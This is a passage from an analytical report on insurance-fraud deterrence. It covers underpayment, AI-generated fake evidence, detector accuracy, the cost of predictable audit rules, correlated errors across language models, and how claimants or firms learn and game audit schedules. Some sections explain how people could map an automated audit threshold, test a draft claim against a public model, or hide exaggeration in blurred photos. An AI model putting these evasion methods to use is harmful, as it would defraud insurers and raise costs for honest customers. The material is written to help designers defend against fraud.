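### Underpayment in actual settlements

In *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies*, Crocker and Tennyson (2002) tested the theory on injuries from car accidents. Their model predicts that insurers will pay less of each extra dollar claimed when a loss is easier to exaggerate, up to the point where lawsuits and penalties for bad faith make this too expensive. In *Study*, Hays (2002) reports that the data came from a 1987 survey of about 13,000 claims that 34 car insurers had closed in a two-week period. Roughly three quarters involved a sprain,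 and a third included lost wages, which a claimant can inflate by staying off work.

The table gives the results from the University of Michigan Business School's *Study Shows Insurers Underpay Claims To Discourage Fraud*. Financial damages cover medical bills, lost wages and rehabilitation, while the total also includes compensation for pain and suffering.

| Type of claim | Financial damages per extra dollar claimed | Total payment per extra dollar claimed |
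|---|---|---|
| Sprains | $0.71 | $1.02 |
| Other injuries | $0.78 | $1.54 |
| With lost wages | $0.71 | $1.03 |
| Without lost wages | $0.80 | $1.60 |

The differences go in the predicted direction and are much larger in the totals. But the insurers had only reduced the incentive to exaggerate, since a claimant with a sprain who added a dollar to her bills still gained about a dollar.

It is less clear that the insurers did this on purpose. A lawyer for the American Insurance Association told Hays that there was no conscious strategy to underpay, and that serious injuries received generous compensation. Adjusters who merely distrusted sprains could have produced a similar pattern. In their 1999 working paper, Crocker and Tennyson say that their findings hold up against alternative interpretations, but settlement figures alone can't show what the insurers intended. The distinction may not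 matter much for an AI claims handler, because a model that learns from past settlements could learn to pay less for sprains even if nobody chose that policy.

Crocker accepted that some legitimate claims might be "shorted", and compared this to charging all 24-year-old men high premiums even though some drive very well. The comparison is not entirely fair to the injured, because a young driver sees the premium before he buys insurance, whereas these claimants were seeking money from another driver's insurer, which they had not chosen.

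Underpayment might also make people feel entitled to exaggerate. In *Contract design and insurance fraud* (Lammers and Schiller, 2010), participants insured one another in groups of four for five rounds. Nobody checked claims or punished liars, so a purely selfish player would have claimed the maximum every time. Many players lied only occasionally or never. When the contract made players bear 5 points of every loss, they exaggerated real losses more and invented more losses than under full coverage. A point was worth only ten cents, so people might behave differently with a month's wages at stake.

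Lammers and Schiller also cite a 2001 study of Canadian car insurance by Dionne and Gagné, which estimated that raising the deductible from $250 to $500 increased the average claim by 15% to 32%. The average also rises when owners stop reporting small losses, so the estimate's reliability depends on how well the study separated this effect from exaggeration.

In the falsification model, this resentment would lower g, because g partly reflects how guilty claimants feel about lying. If cutting the slope from 1 to 0.8 made them resentful enough to lower g from 0.01 to 0.008, they would still inflate by 100. Lammers and Schiller had more success with a contract that raised premiums by 2 points after a claim and lowered them by 1 point otherwise, under which players invented fewer losses. In the last round, when players had no future premium to protect, they behaved much as they did under full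 coverage, so they don't seem to have resented the contract.

### Claimants who make audits more expensive

Some claimants obstruct the audit instead of forging evidence. They might throw away the damaged phone, or answer each question with fifty pages of documents. Bond and Crocker (1997), in *Hardball and the soft touch*, study policyholders who can spend money to make their losses harder to verify, hoping for a larger settlement. The best contract overpays losses that are easy to monitor and underpays claims that cost more to verify. The insurer in the running example might pay 1,020 for a bicycle with a serial number in a shop's records and 900 for one without. An owner who hid the record would then lose 120, but an honest owner who bought the bicycle for cash at a market would also get 120 less.

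Picard's study of manipulated audit costs considers an insurer that also can't see how much work its auditor has done. He finds that the auditor's fee should depend on the result of the audit. If the auditor dislikes risk, the policyholder should bear a share of the loss, and if the auditor can't tolerate any risk, the policy should cap the payout.

Obstruction does more harm when the insurer has not committed to its audits. Suppose liars in the running example can raise the cost of auditing their own claims from 100 to 300, and the insurer discovers this only once an audit is under way. The insurer will then start auditing when 12.5% of claims are false instead of 10%, and the number of false claims will rise from 11.1 to 14.3. An AI claims handler can resist some of this obstruction, because reading fifty pages costs it little more than reading one, but it can't examine a phone that has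 been destroyed.

### AI-made photographs and documents

Image and text generators have made evidence much easier to fake, and insurers say that claimants are using them to do so. *Aviva stops 'record levels of claims fraud' as AI is abused* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the British insurer stopped more claims fraud in 2025 than ever before, as fraudsters increasingly used AI-generated images and documents. *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (Insurance Business, 2026) reported in October that Australian insurers thought their defences had not kept pace. *'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'* (Cawley, 2026) covers another warning, from November, of a major rise in fraud.

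All this makes an increase likely but does not show how large it is. An insurer can count only the fraud it catches, and that number also rises when it gains customers or buys better software. There seems to be no industry-wide measure of how common AI-made evidence is. Even exaggerated claims in general are hard to quantify, according to Feess and colleagues, because insurers disclose little about what they detect and probably only a small part of it reaches the courts.

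Verisk, a data firm that sells fraud-detection products to insurers, commissioned two surveys in the United States between December 2025 and January 2026, one of 1,000 consumers and one of 300 claims professionals at manager level or above. According to Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026), 99% of the professionals had come across manipulated or AI-altered documentation, but this figure doesn't show how often they did. Two thirds believed that such fraud often or very often goes undetected, though they were guessing about cases they had not seen.

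Among consumers, 36% said they might well touch up a photo or document to help a claim, even if the insurer's rules forbade it. Among the youngest adults 55% said so, and among baby boomers 12%. Far fewer approved of outright deception: 15% thought it acceptable to exaggerate damage in a photo, 13% to create a photo of damage that never happened, and 11% to alter the amount on an invoice. People may say such things more readily than they do them, or may hide what they do. About half saw nothing wrong with adjusting a photo's brightness to make damage easier to see, so edited photos are often not meant to deceive.

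### How far to trust a detector

In the same surveys, 58% of the professionals were very confident that they could detect edits to real photos or videos, but only 32% were as confident about deepfakes, which are synthetic images or recordings that look real. 38% complained that their tools missed too many fakes, and 35% that they raised too many false alarms. Confidence is a poor substitute for testing, so a designer should insist on knowing how often a tool misses fakes and how often it raises false alarms. Both rates should be measured on photos and invoices of known origin, similar to those claimants send, and measured again whenever a better image generator appears.

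In the running example, suppose a detector flags every edited image, including those from the 36% of honest claimants who edit theirs, and flags 90% of false claims. The insurer can deter opportunists by auditing 56% of flagged claims, which means auditing about 20 honest people instead of the 50 it would audit without the detector. If generators improve until the detector flags only 30% of false claims, the insurer would have to audit every flagged claim and 29% of the others, which means auditing about 54 honest people. It would do better to ignore the detector, because the detector would now flag honest claims slightly more often than false ones.

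Using the detector as the audit is even riskier. If an audit detects a fraction d of the false claims it examines, the insurer must audit each claim with probability 0.5/d. An audit that detects 60% of fakes must therefore cover 83% of claims, and one that detects fewer than half can't deter an opportunist even if the insurer audits every claim.

Deterrence also depends on what claimants believe. Only about a fifth of the consumers Verisk surveyed thought insurers were very likely to detect edits or deepfakes, although 60% expected legal action or criminal charges for someone who was caught. An insurer with a good detector might therefore deter more fraud by showing claimants that it works.

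### Flatter payments, better evidence or more audits

A designer can respond to cheap fakes by flattening payments, asking for evidence that is harder to fake, or auditing more. Flatter payments work best against padding, but the formula k/g overstates how well they work when the padding is AI-made. The formula assumes that bigger lies cost more, but an image generator can make a picture of a 2,000 dent as cheaply as a picture of a 200 one. If a fake of any size costs 5, a claimant who lies will claim the largest believable amount. Flattening payments modestly won't stop her, because she will keep lying as long as she stands to gain more than 5.

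A flat payment still works. An insurer could pay 150 for spoiled food to every customer whose power was off for more than a day, and stop asking for photographs of freezers. A customer with an empty freezer would also collect 150, and a family that had just stocked up would be out of pocket. For small losses this may well be better than judging pictures that anyone can generate, but for large losses it would defeat the purpose of the insurance.

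Better evidence helps against invented losses as well. If faking the evidence for a claim costs an opportunist f, the deterrence probability falls to

(t − f) / (t + B)

In the running example, a fake that takes 200 worth of time and skill lowers it from 0.50 to 0.40. When AI brings that cost close to zero, the insurer needs 10 more audits a year, at a cost of 1,000. Conversely, every 100 that a new requirement adds to the cost of faking saves the insurer 5 in audits per honest claim. The requirement is therefore worthwhile if complying with it costs an honest claimant less than a twentieth of what it costs a liar to fake. (An insurer that hasn't committed to its audits would save nothing, just as it gains nothing from larger fines.)

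Asking for more paperwork will often fail this test. In Verisk's survey, 45% of the professionals expected stricter documentation or proof-of-loss requirements within three to five years. If a language model can write the extra documents in seconds, honest claimants, who have to find real ones, will do nearly all the extra work.

Live capture works better for now. The claimant films the damaged item in the insurer's app, which prompts them to turn it over or show the serial number. This takes an honest claimant a few minutes, while a liar has to stage the damage or feed a fake video into the app. Faking the video will probably get easier as video generators improve, and live capture can't help with a stolen bicycle because the owner no longer has it.

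Records that the insurer obtains directly from a third party are harder to fake, because the claimant never handles them. A power company can confirm which streets lost electricity, and a shop can confirm what it sold. Such a record usually proves only part of a claim, since proof of a sale doesn't prove a theft. A repair shop that profits from a bigger bill is also not really a third party. But third-party records don't become less reliable as image generators improve, so a designer should usually look for them before demanding more evidence from the claimant.

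When evidence is easy to fake, more audits help only if auditors check sources beyond the claimant's own files. Examining a generated invoice more closely may reveal nothing wrong, but a call to the firm named on it can establish whether it is real. Sprains are harder to verify because there may be no outside record and nothing for an investigator to inspect. In those cases, the insurer is left with making payments vary less with the claimed severity of the injury, so the most badly injured claimants receive less.

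## Working out what claimants can predict, and what it costs

An audit rate of 50% deters every opportunist in the running example, but only if none of them can tell which claims the insurer will audit. This is hard to work out with human adjusters, but it may be easy with a model that applies one rule to every claim.

Suppose the insurer replaces its adjusters with such a model. The model selects claims for audit by a fixed rule that uses only features claimants control, such as the amount, the kind of item and the wording of the story. It selects half of all honest claims, and the insurer keeps its word and audits every claim the model selects.

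### The cost of a known rule

If no opportunist knows the rule, they all stay honest. The insurer spends 5,000 on audits, less than half of the 11,111 it would spend with human adjusters who cannot commit to auditing.

If all 45 opportunists know the rule, they file only claims that pass it. The insurer pays them 45,000 and still spends 5,000 on audits. It would do better never to audit, because its audits now reach only honest people.

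If a share s of the opportunists knows the rule and the rest stay honest, the total cost is

5,000 + 45,000s

This cost exceeds 11,111 once s passes about 14%. It is 11,000 with six informed liars and 12,000 with seven, so seven are enough to leave the insurer worse off than it was with its adjusters.

The insurer might not notice that claimants have learned the rule. Its audits find no false claims whether nobody knows the rule or everybody does. The number of claims rises, but only by six or seven at the point where the model starts to cost more. The number of true losses among 1,000 policyholders typically varies by nine or ten a year by chance, which would hide the increase.

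### What the 14% depends on

The break-even share is only as good as the assumptions behind it. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption in the example | Alternative | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| Each informed opportunist files one false claim a year | He files two | 7% |
| There are 45 opportunists | There are 450 | 1% |
| Uninformed opportunists all stay honest | Five of them lie anyway | 7% |
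| Adjusters have no commitment to auditing | Their dislike of being cheated cuts the cost to 10,000 | 11% |
| Informed opportunists never meet an audit | The insurer audits a fifth of their claims | 17% |
| Opportunists cannot predict adjusters | They partly can, which raises the cost to 15,000 | 22% |
| Software and adjusters cost the same to run | Software saves 5,000 a year | 25% |

The number of opportunists matters so much because adjusters without commitment face about 11 false claims a year however many opportunists there are, while an insurer with a fixed rule loses 1,000 to every person who has learned it. It is therefore safer to remember the break-even point as about six people than as 14%.

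Claimants who can partly predict audits cost the insurer nearly as much as those who can fully predict them. If an informed opportunist still faces a 20% chance of an audit, he can expect to gain 600 from a false claim, so he files it. The insurer catches a fifth of these liars, which saves it only a little. As with fraud scores, a designer needs to know the audit probability that the best-informed claimants face.

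In the example, the rule also stays the same all year. Many firms instead keep their rules secret and retrain their models from time to time. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) call this the "industry approach" in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. In their simulations, it can perform poorly and may settle slowly or never. Changing the rules would help an insurer only if it could change them faster than claimants could learn them. An opportunist who invents a loss can also choose when to claim for it, so he can wait until he has worked out the latest rules.

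### How claimants learn a rule

Anyone with a genuine loss can test the rule safely, because an audit of a true claim causes her at most some inconvenience. Suppose the model audits every claim above some limit between 0 and 1,000. Nineteen true claims, spaced evenly from 50 to 950, would locate the limit to within 50. A single policyholder in the running example has a loss about once in ten years, so she would never learn the rule from her own claims. But the 1,000 policyholders together have 100 true losses a year. If they shared their audit results on a forum, they would have nineteen in about ten weeks, although real losses would not be spaced so evenly. A more complicated rule would take longer to learn, but opportunists need to find only one kind of claim that reliably passes.

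People already share this sort of advice. Björkegren and colleagues found more than 50,000 websites and 3,000 YouTube videos containing the phrase "hack your credit score". They also report that manipulation has become common among users of digital credit, which are small loans that a phone app grants based on how people use their phones. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, qualifying for a larger loan was one of the top five reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts.

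An insurer's questions can also reveal what it cares about. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which a census added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people underreported owning one by 16%, apparently to seem poorer. If a claims bot asks for the serial number only when a claim is above 500, customers can learn something about its limit.

Professional intermediaries learn faster than their customers because they see more cases. A repair shop that handles 200 insured repairs a year has more evidence about an insurer's rule than any policyholder, and it gains from larger bills. In a well-documented case from Colombia, intermediaries exploited the formula for a poverty score that the government used to decide who could receive welfare benefits, including health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found a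 sharp break in the distribution of scores exactly at the eligibility threshold. The break coincided with the formula's release to local officials, and it was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. According to Björkegren and colleagues, the manipulation amounted to about 7% of the national health and social security budget.

Households can manipulate their welfare scores without help from corrupt officials. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found that household scores in a national welfare programme in Georgia bunched at a threshold where benefits changed. An insurer with a fixed limit should check its own data for a similar cluster of claims just below that limit.

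Software that files claims for people could learn faster still. A person has to notice a loophole, remember it and tell somebody, while a program that files for 10,000 customers can record every outcome and change all its later claims at once. The share s might then jump from almost nothing to a majority in one update, with no gradual rise to warn the insurer. This follows from how such software would work, but no study seems to have measured it for insurance claims.

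To estimate how easily claimants could learn an audit rule, a designer can simulate their attempts. The insurer already has records of which claims its model selected for audit. It can train a simple program on 20, 100 or 1,000 of these records, using only the features that claimants can see, and then use the program to generate claims that it predicts will escape audit. If the insurer's model would audit fewer than half of these claims, a group of claimants with access to that many results would no longer be deterred. The test may understate the risk because claimants can also use information that is not in the program's training data, such as advice from former employees.

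### One model at many insurers

An insurer that buys its model from a vendor may use the same decision rule as its competitors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) calls this algorithmic monoculture, where competing firms rely on a common model and so make the same mistakes. Researchers mostly worry that the same person will be rejected everywhere. Insurers facing fraud also have to worry that a false claim that passes at one of them will pass at all of them.

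Suppose ten insurers like the one in the example use the same model. Together, their customers have 1,000 true losses a year, so they could gather the nineteen results in about one week instead of ten weeks. Anyone who learned the rule could then use it against all ten insurers, or sell it to 450 opportunists instead of 45. Buying the same model from a vendor saves each insurer money, but it exposes all of them to losses when somebody works out the rule.

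Buying from different vendors may help less than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. An insurer that buys one vendor's best model could therefore have much the same blind spots as a competitor that buys another's.

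Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm used a language model chosen at random, about 20% received none. An honest applicant rejected by one firm therefore has a much lower chance at the next than if the firms ranked independently, and the same is presumably true of dishonest claimants.

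Two forecasting studies give a rough idea of the size of the correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, though some of the models may have seen some of the answers in training. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. The papers measured error differently, which may explain part of the gap, and neither studied claims.

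Suppose the lower figure of 0.40 applies to audit decisions. Two insurers each audit half of all claims, using different models, and an opportunist has learned which claims the first does not audit. If he files one of those claims with the second, his chance of an audit is 30% instead of 50%, so he lies. The second insurer would have to audit about 69% of its claims to deter him, even though he knows nothing about its model.

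Correlated errors also let a claimant rehearse. He can show a draft claim to a publicly available model, ask what looks suspicious, and revise it until nothing does. Nor can an insurer get much protection by asking several copies of its own model for a second opinion. If N forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* calculates that ten copies of one model are worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and that ten different models are worth about 2.2.

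### Adjusters who disagree with one another

Human adjusters are much less consistent than most of their managers believe. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein define noise as unwanted differences between judgments of the same case. Two of them helped an insurance company run a "noise audit", which gives several employees identical files and compares their answers. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), the median difference between claims adjusters was 43% of the payout. Underwriters, who set the price of a policy, differed by 55%. When the three asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected, the median answer was 10%.

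The method is simple enough for any insurer to repeat. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in an earlier article also called *Noise*, describe noise audits at two financial firms, with about 70 participants at one and about 50 at the other. Managers wrote realistic cases, and employees spent half a day putting a dollar figure on two to four of them. They all worked on the same day, to prevent leaks, and nobody told them the study was about consistency. For each pair of employees, the researchers divided the difference between their figures by the average of the two. The results averaged 48% at one firm and 60% at the other. Employees with at least five years of experience disagreed about as much as everyone else.

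Two adjusters whose valuations differ by 43% of their average might value the same stolen bicycle at 785 and 1,215. That is unfair to the customer who gets the lower valuation, and it does nothing to deter fraud. Noise in decisions about whom to audit, however, can deter it. Suppose half of the insurer's adjusters audit every claim and the other half audit none. Customers with identical claims get very different treatment, but an opportunist who can't tell who will handle his claim faces a 50% chance of an audit, just as he would if claims were picked at random, and stays honest.

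The protection depends on the kind of noise. If some adjusters are more lenient than others, an opportunist who reaches a strict one by telephone can hang up and call again. He would find it harder to exploit an adjuster who distrusts one story for reasons of her own, or who is more suspicious on some days than others. Adjusters also share training and habits, and a claimant who knows that they all check claims above 500 can predict those checks as well as he could predict a model's.

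The noise audits measured how much people would pay or charge, not which claims they would investigate. Adjusters who disagree by 43% about the value of a routine claim probably also disagree about which claims look suspicious, but the published figures don't show this. An insurer about to replace its adjusters could find out by giving them all the same 50 files and asking which they would audit. It could then compare a claimant's uncertainty before and after the change.

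### How consistent models are

Kahneman and Rosenfield's article recommends replacing human judgment with simple formulas where possible, because a formula always gives the same output for the same input. This makes valuations fairer and more accurate, but when a formula chooses which claims to audit, it removes the noise that protected the insurer by making audits hard to predict. Language models are less consistent than formulas, so in principle their inconsistency could replace that noise.

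Measurements of that inconsistency differ greatly. *The Stability Trap* (2026) had language models judge repeatedly whether a text followed its instructions, and found that their verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose repeatedly between the same pairs of answers, and each changed its verdict about 14% of the time on average. The rate varied widely by question, from zero on about a third of the 29 questions to 56% on one. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) found that both human experts and language models were inconsistent in decisions on disability benefits.

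Even the higher figures would not deter many opportunists. If a model reversed 14% of its decisions at random, an informed liar would have a 14% chance of an audit and could expect to gain 720. In practice his chance would probably be lower, because a model's decisions vary mainly in borderline cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran a specialised decision model five times over a set of graded answers. About 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, and in every such case the model's average probability was within 0.1 of the cut-off. An opportunist who keeps his claim well away from the cut-off would face almost none of this variation. Honest claimants do not tailor their claims like this, so the inconsistency would mostly affect them.

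### Field evidence on rules and inspections that people can predict

Björkegren and colleagues tested how people respond to a known rule in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app then offered rewards for appearing to be a certain type of person, for example up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if it classified them as having a high income. Some participants learned details of the rule the app used. When participants knew the rule, the predictions of standard models became 23% worse on average, compared with about 8% for a model designed to allow for manipulation.

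The second model did better because it relied less on behaviour that people could easily change. The researchers had measured this by paying participants to alter particular habits. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and texts, which are cheap, were easier than calls. Complicated measures, such as how much the length of calls varied, were harder to manipulate than simple averages. The same ordering probably exists in claims. Anyone can reword a story or claim 490 instead of 510 for nothing, while it takes patience to buy a policy two years before inventing a loss. A rule based on wording should therefore lose much more than 23% of its value once people know it. (These results come from the 2020 version of the paper, which its authors have since revised as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).)

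American nursing homes receive unannounced inspections about once a year, but the dates are easy to guess because 74% of inspections take place between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) combined inspection records with daily payroll data, measures of care and death records. They built an index of the homes' effort, based mainly on staffing levels, and tracked it between inspections.

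Effort was low in the middle of the cycle, when homes had little reason to expect an inspector, and rose as the next inspection approached. Patients' survival followed the same pattern. The study estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in effort lowers deaths by 5.4%. It found little sign that homes admitted healthier patients at certain times. In states with shorter cycles, effort rose sooner, which suggests that homes were responding to the risk of inspection and not to something else that changes over a year.

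Gandhi and colleagues then used these estimates to model how nursing homes would behave under other schedules with the same number of inspections.

| Timing of inspections | Lives saved a year, compared with no inspections |
|---|---|
| Fully predictable | 771 |
| As now | 886 |
| Fully unpredictable | 978 |

Making inspection timing unpredictable would save as many additional lives as carrying out 10% more inspections (12% in the 2025 version of the paper). Regulators would lose a little information because some homes would go longer without an inspection. On the paper's scale, information would fall from 56.3% to 54.8%. Extra inspections would also save more lives if homes couldn't foresee them. The published figures imply that 25% more inspections would save about 247 more lives a year with unpredictable timing and about 202 with fully predictable timing. These counts of lives depend on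 the model, although the pattern of effort was observed directly.

*Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* found that nursing homes respond strongly during an inspection, but that nearly all of the response disappears as soon as the inspection ends.

Restaurants adjust even at very short notice. Many hotels, grocery stores and food courts in Los Angeles County contain several food businesses. When an inspector visits more than one of them on the same day, all but the first can probably anticipate the visit. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, compared each of 1,913 such businesses with itself across 9,545 inspections between 2015 and 2018. On days when a business received the only inspection in its building, inspectors found 7.75% more violations and 16.3% more of the most serious kind.

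These effects are a minimum, since one business in each group is always surprised. Makofske also checked that lone inspections were not just follow-ups to bad results. But the absolute numbers are small, with about one more violation of the most serious kind in every 36 inspections.

The inspection studies support the view that people relax when they know nobody is checking, but the changes are around 10%, far smaller than in the running example, where every informed opportunist lies. A nursing home cannot dismiss its whole staff for six months and rehire them in time for the inspector, whereas an opportunist decides about each claim separately and can freely change his mind. A restaurant with a few hours' warning also knows less than a claimant who has seen the rule. The inspection figures may therefore well understate the effect for claims, although the example probably exaggerates it.

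Making audits less predictable does not always help, and Gandhi and colleagues note that theory alone does not settle whether it will. In their data, effort rises quickly when a small risk of inspection appears and more slowly as the risk grows, which favours spreading the risk evenly. The opportunists in the example, by contrast, ignore any audit rate below 50%. Suppose the insurer can audit only 30% of claims, and 60% of its customers have home policies while the rest have phone policies. If it audits both kinds at 30%, all 45 opportunists lie and the total cost is 35,850. If it announces that it will audit half of home claims and no phone claims, it deters the 27 opportunists with home policies and pays the other 18, for a total cost of 21,000. This works only because a person with a home policy cannot file a phone claim. If the audit rate depended on something claimants could change,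 they would all move to the unaudited group.

### Simulations of firms that game rules and schedules

Two simulations from 2026 examine what happens when firms can read the rules that apply to them. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates 80 firms that repeatedly choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. The firms learn by trial and error which strategies are profitable and sometimes copy successful competitors. The paper compares vague rules with "computable" ones, which software can read and test.

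Replacing vague rules with computable ones raised the share of firms just inside the legal limit from 36.7% to 41.1%, and harm to consumers from 0.175 to 0.202 on the simulation's scale. Computable rules also make it easier to measure how close firms are to the limit, which could look like a change in behaviour. The simulation therefore tracked firms' actual conduct separately from the regulator's measurements. The measured share near the limit rose much more, from 28.1% to 40.3%, so a regulator relying on its measurements would have overestimated the change in conduct. An insurer could make the same mistake after installing a more precise model.

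Updating the rules in response to harm hardly changed how many firms stayed near the limit, because the firms moved with the limit. This agrees with what Björkegren and colleagues found about retraining. Copying had surprisingly little effect. Without it, the share near the limit fell only from 41.3% to 40.5% in a smaller set of runs. But each simulated firm had 240 rounds to learn for itself. Policyholders who make one claim in ten years can't learn that way, so shared advice probably matters much more for them.

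Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a firm that reports a figure to an auditor twelve times. The auditor checks four of the reports, chosen at random. In one version, the firm knows which four will be checked, so it reports those honestly and exaggerates the other eight, and the auditor never detects it. In another version, the firm knows only that four will be checked. If it exaggerates every report, the auditor catches it in all 30 runs, after 1.3 rounds on average. If it exaggerates only the reports it guesses won't be checked, the auditor also catches it in every run, after 2.1 rounds on average.

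The simulation also includes a firm that hides its exaggeration by supplying less evidence. When a report is based on a sample of 1,000 cases, the auditor questions any gap larger than about 3 percentage points. With only 100 cases, the auditor allows gaps of almost 10 points because chance variation is larger, so an exaggeration of 5 points passes even when the auditor checks it. Similarly, a claimant who knows that a model resolves doubts about blurred photographs in the claimant's favour could hide an exaggeration by submitting blurred photographs.

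These results support only limited conclusions. The firm that knows the schedule escapes detection because the programmers told it to be honest whenever the auditor was looking. Burnat and Davidson give their firms no profits or penalties, so a firm can't decide that lying is no longer worth the risk, and the simulation can't show deterrence. The firms in He's simulation do respond to profits and penalties, but He chose those numbers rather than estimating them from a real industry, and also assumed that firms copy each other more when rules are computable. Statistical tests on such data show only that the results are not due to chance in the program's random numbers.

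Simulations can show that certain assumptions are enough to produce gaming and which of them matter most, but not how many real people would behave this way, how quickly they would learn, or how many would be too honest to try. An insurer that wants to know whether seven of its customers have learned its rule will have to check its own claims.

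## Disclosing the policy while keeping each audit unpredictable

An insurer usually shouldn't keep everything about its audits secret, even though a known rule can cost it money. Knowing how often the insurer audits generally deters a claimant from lying. Knowing which features make an audit more likely helps him only if some false claims are audited too rarely to deter him. But if he knows that the claim he is about to file won't be audited, he can lie safely.

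### What the insurer can safely publish

An insurer that has committed to a high enough audit rate should want opportunists to know it, because the commitment doesn't deter those who underestimate the rate. If the insurer in the running example audited half of all claims without disclosing the rate, and the 45 opportunists' guesses were spread evenly between 20% and 80%, half of them would guess too low and lie. Audits and false claims would then cost the insurer nearly 17,400, compared with 5,000 when everybody knows the rate.

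Road policing offers some evidence on publicising enforcement. *Ambiguity and enforcement* (Calford and DeAngelo, 2022) cites a programme in Tennessee that advertised almost 900 checkpoints on television and radio and in newspapers. A 1999 study credited it with cutting fatal drunk-driving crashes by over 20%, though that figure combines the effects of the checkpoints and the advertising. The paper also cites a 2019 study from India that advises against fixed checkpoints because drivers learn where they are and avoid them. An insurer could likewise advertise its audits without revealing which claims it will check.

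Publishing the features that raise the chance of an audit is riskier. A designer can test a policy by imagining that every opportunist has the full list of audit probabilities. The policy passes if every false claim he could file would still be audited with at least the deterrence probability, because the list then doesn't help him. Audit rates that rise with the size of the claim, in line with the deterrence probability, pass this test. Auditing 60% of bicycle claims and 20% of phone claims fails it if both are worth 1,000, because an opportunist with both kinds of cover would claim for a phone. Keeping the rates secret would hide this weakness only until claimants learned the rule.

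Some warning signs work only because liars don't know about them. The insurer has good reason to keep those secret, but it should set its other audit rates assuming the signs will leak. A duty to explain decisions may also force it to disclose more than it would like.

The insurer has to keep the result of the draw secret until the claim is final. If an opportunist can withdraw without penalty after learning that the insurer has picked his claim for audit, he collects 1,000 half the time and otherwise loses nothing, so no audit rate below 100% deters him. If he can then file again and get a new draw, the insurer will eventually pay him. The insurer should make one draw for each reported loss, however many times the claimant resubmits it, and carry out the audit even if he withdraws.

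### When silence might deter more

The case for announcing the rate assumes that an opportunist treats his best guess as if it were a known probability. Many people instead show ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles whose odds they do not know. Lang and Wambach (2008), in *The fog of fraud*, argue that an insurer can sometimes exploit this dislike by saying nothing. They represent it, together with the amount of doubt, by a number A between 0 and 1. A claimant whose best estimate of the audit rate is p acts as though it were

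p + A(1 − p)

If an opportunist believes the insurer's announcement, his doubt disappears and A falls to zero. In the running example, an opportunist with an A of 0.2 stays honest once p reaches 0.375, because 0.375 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.5. An insurer that announces nothing could therefore keep him honest with about 38 audits a year instead of 50.

Claimants also need a reason to be unsure about audits. In Lang and Wambach's main model, audits cost some insurers more than others, and claimants don't know whether their own insurer's costs are high or low. An insurer that announces no audit policy decides whether to audit after claims arrive.

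To adapt their model to the running example, suppose the fine is 667, which raises the deterrence probability to 0.6, and the insurer keeps the fines it imposes. Half of insurers can audit a claim for 100, and the other half for 400. If no insurer announces its audit rate, the cheap auditors check every claim and the expensive ones check none, so claimants face an audit probability of roughly 0.5. An opportunist who doesn't mind ambiguity will lie, because that probability is below 0.6, but one whose A is above 0.2 will not. If A is spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, half of the opportunists lie, and each insurer receives 22.5 false claims on average.

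| Insurer | Cost if it announces a 60% rate | Cost if it says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Audits cost 100, insurer keeps the fines | 6,000 | −2,750 (a profit) |
| Audits cost 100, state keeps the fines | 6,000 | 12,250 |
| Audits cost 400 | 24,000 | 22,500 |

When insurers keep the fines, those with cheap audits and those with expensive ones both prefer not to announce their audit rates. When the state keeps the fines, an insurer with cheap audits does better to announce its rate. Opportunists could then infer that an insurer that doesn't announce a rate doesn't audit. All 45 of them would lie to it, raising its losses to 45,000, so it would announce a rate as well.

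In this model, silence is therefore better only if insurers make money from the liars they catch, which few private insurers can do on this scale, and if fraud is so attractive that an announced audit rate would have to exceed one half. Lang and Wambach suggest their theory may explain why insurers publish so little about their audits. An insurance executive told them that detailed figures would be bad publicity and might encourage more customers to try fraud. But an insurer that has not committed to an audit rate would also stay silent, because no one would believe a rate it announced.

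Ambiguity about the audit rate is also likely to fade with experience. From a hundred shared audit results, claimants could estimate a rate of 50% to within about ten percentage points.

People also do not always dislike unknown odds. Calford and DeAngelo ran a laboratory experiment based on a driver who can speed on either of two roads or obey the limit. They described it to participants as a supervisor monitoring a worker. The supervisor chose the probability of monitoring each of two risky options and could reveal both probabilities or only their total. In one version, a risky option paid 100 points with a probability of 0.9 minus the probability of monitoring, and the safe option paid 100 points half the time. Monitoring each risky option with a probability of 0.4 was therefore enough to remove the expected gain from choosing it over the safe one.

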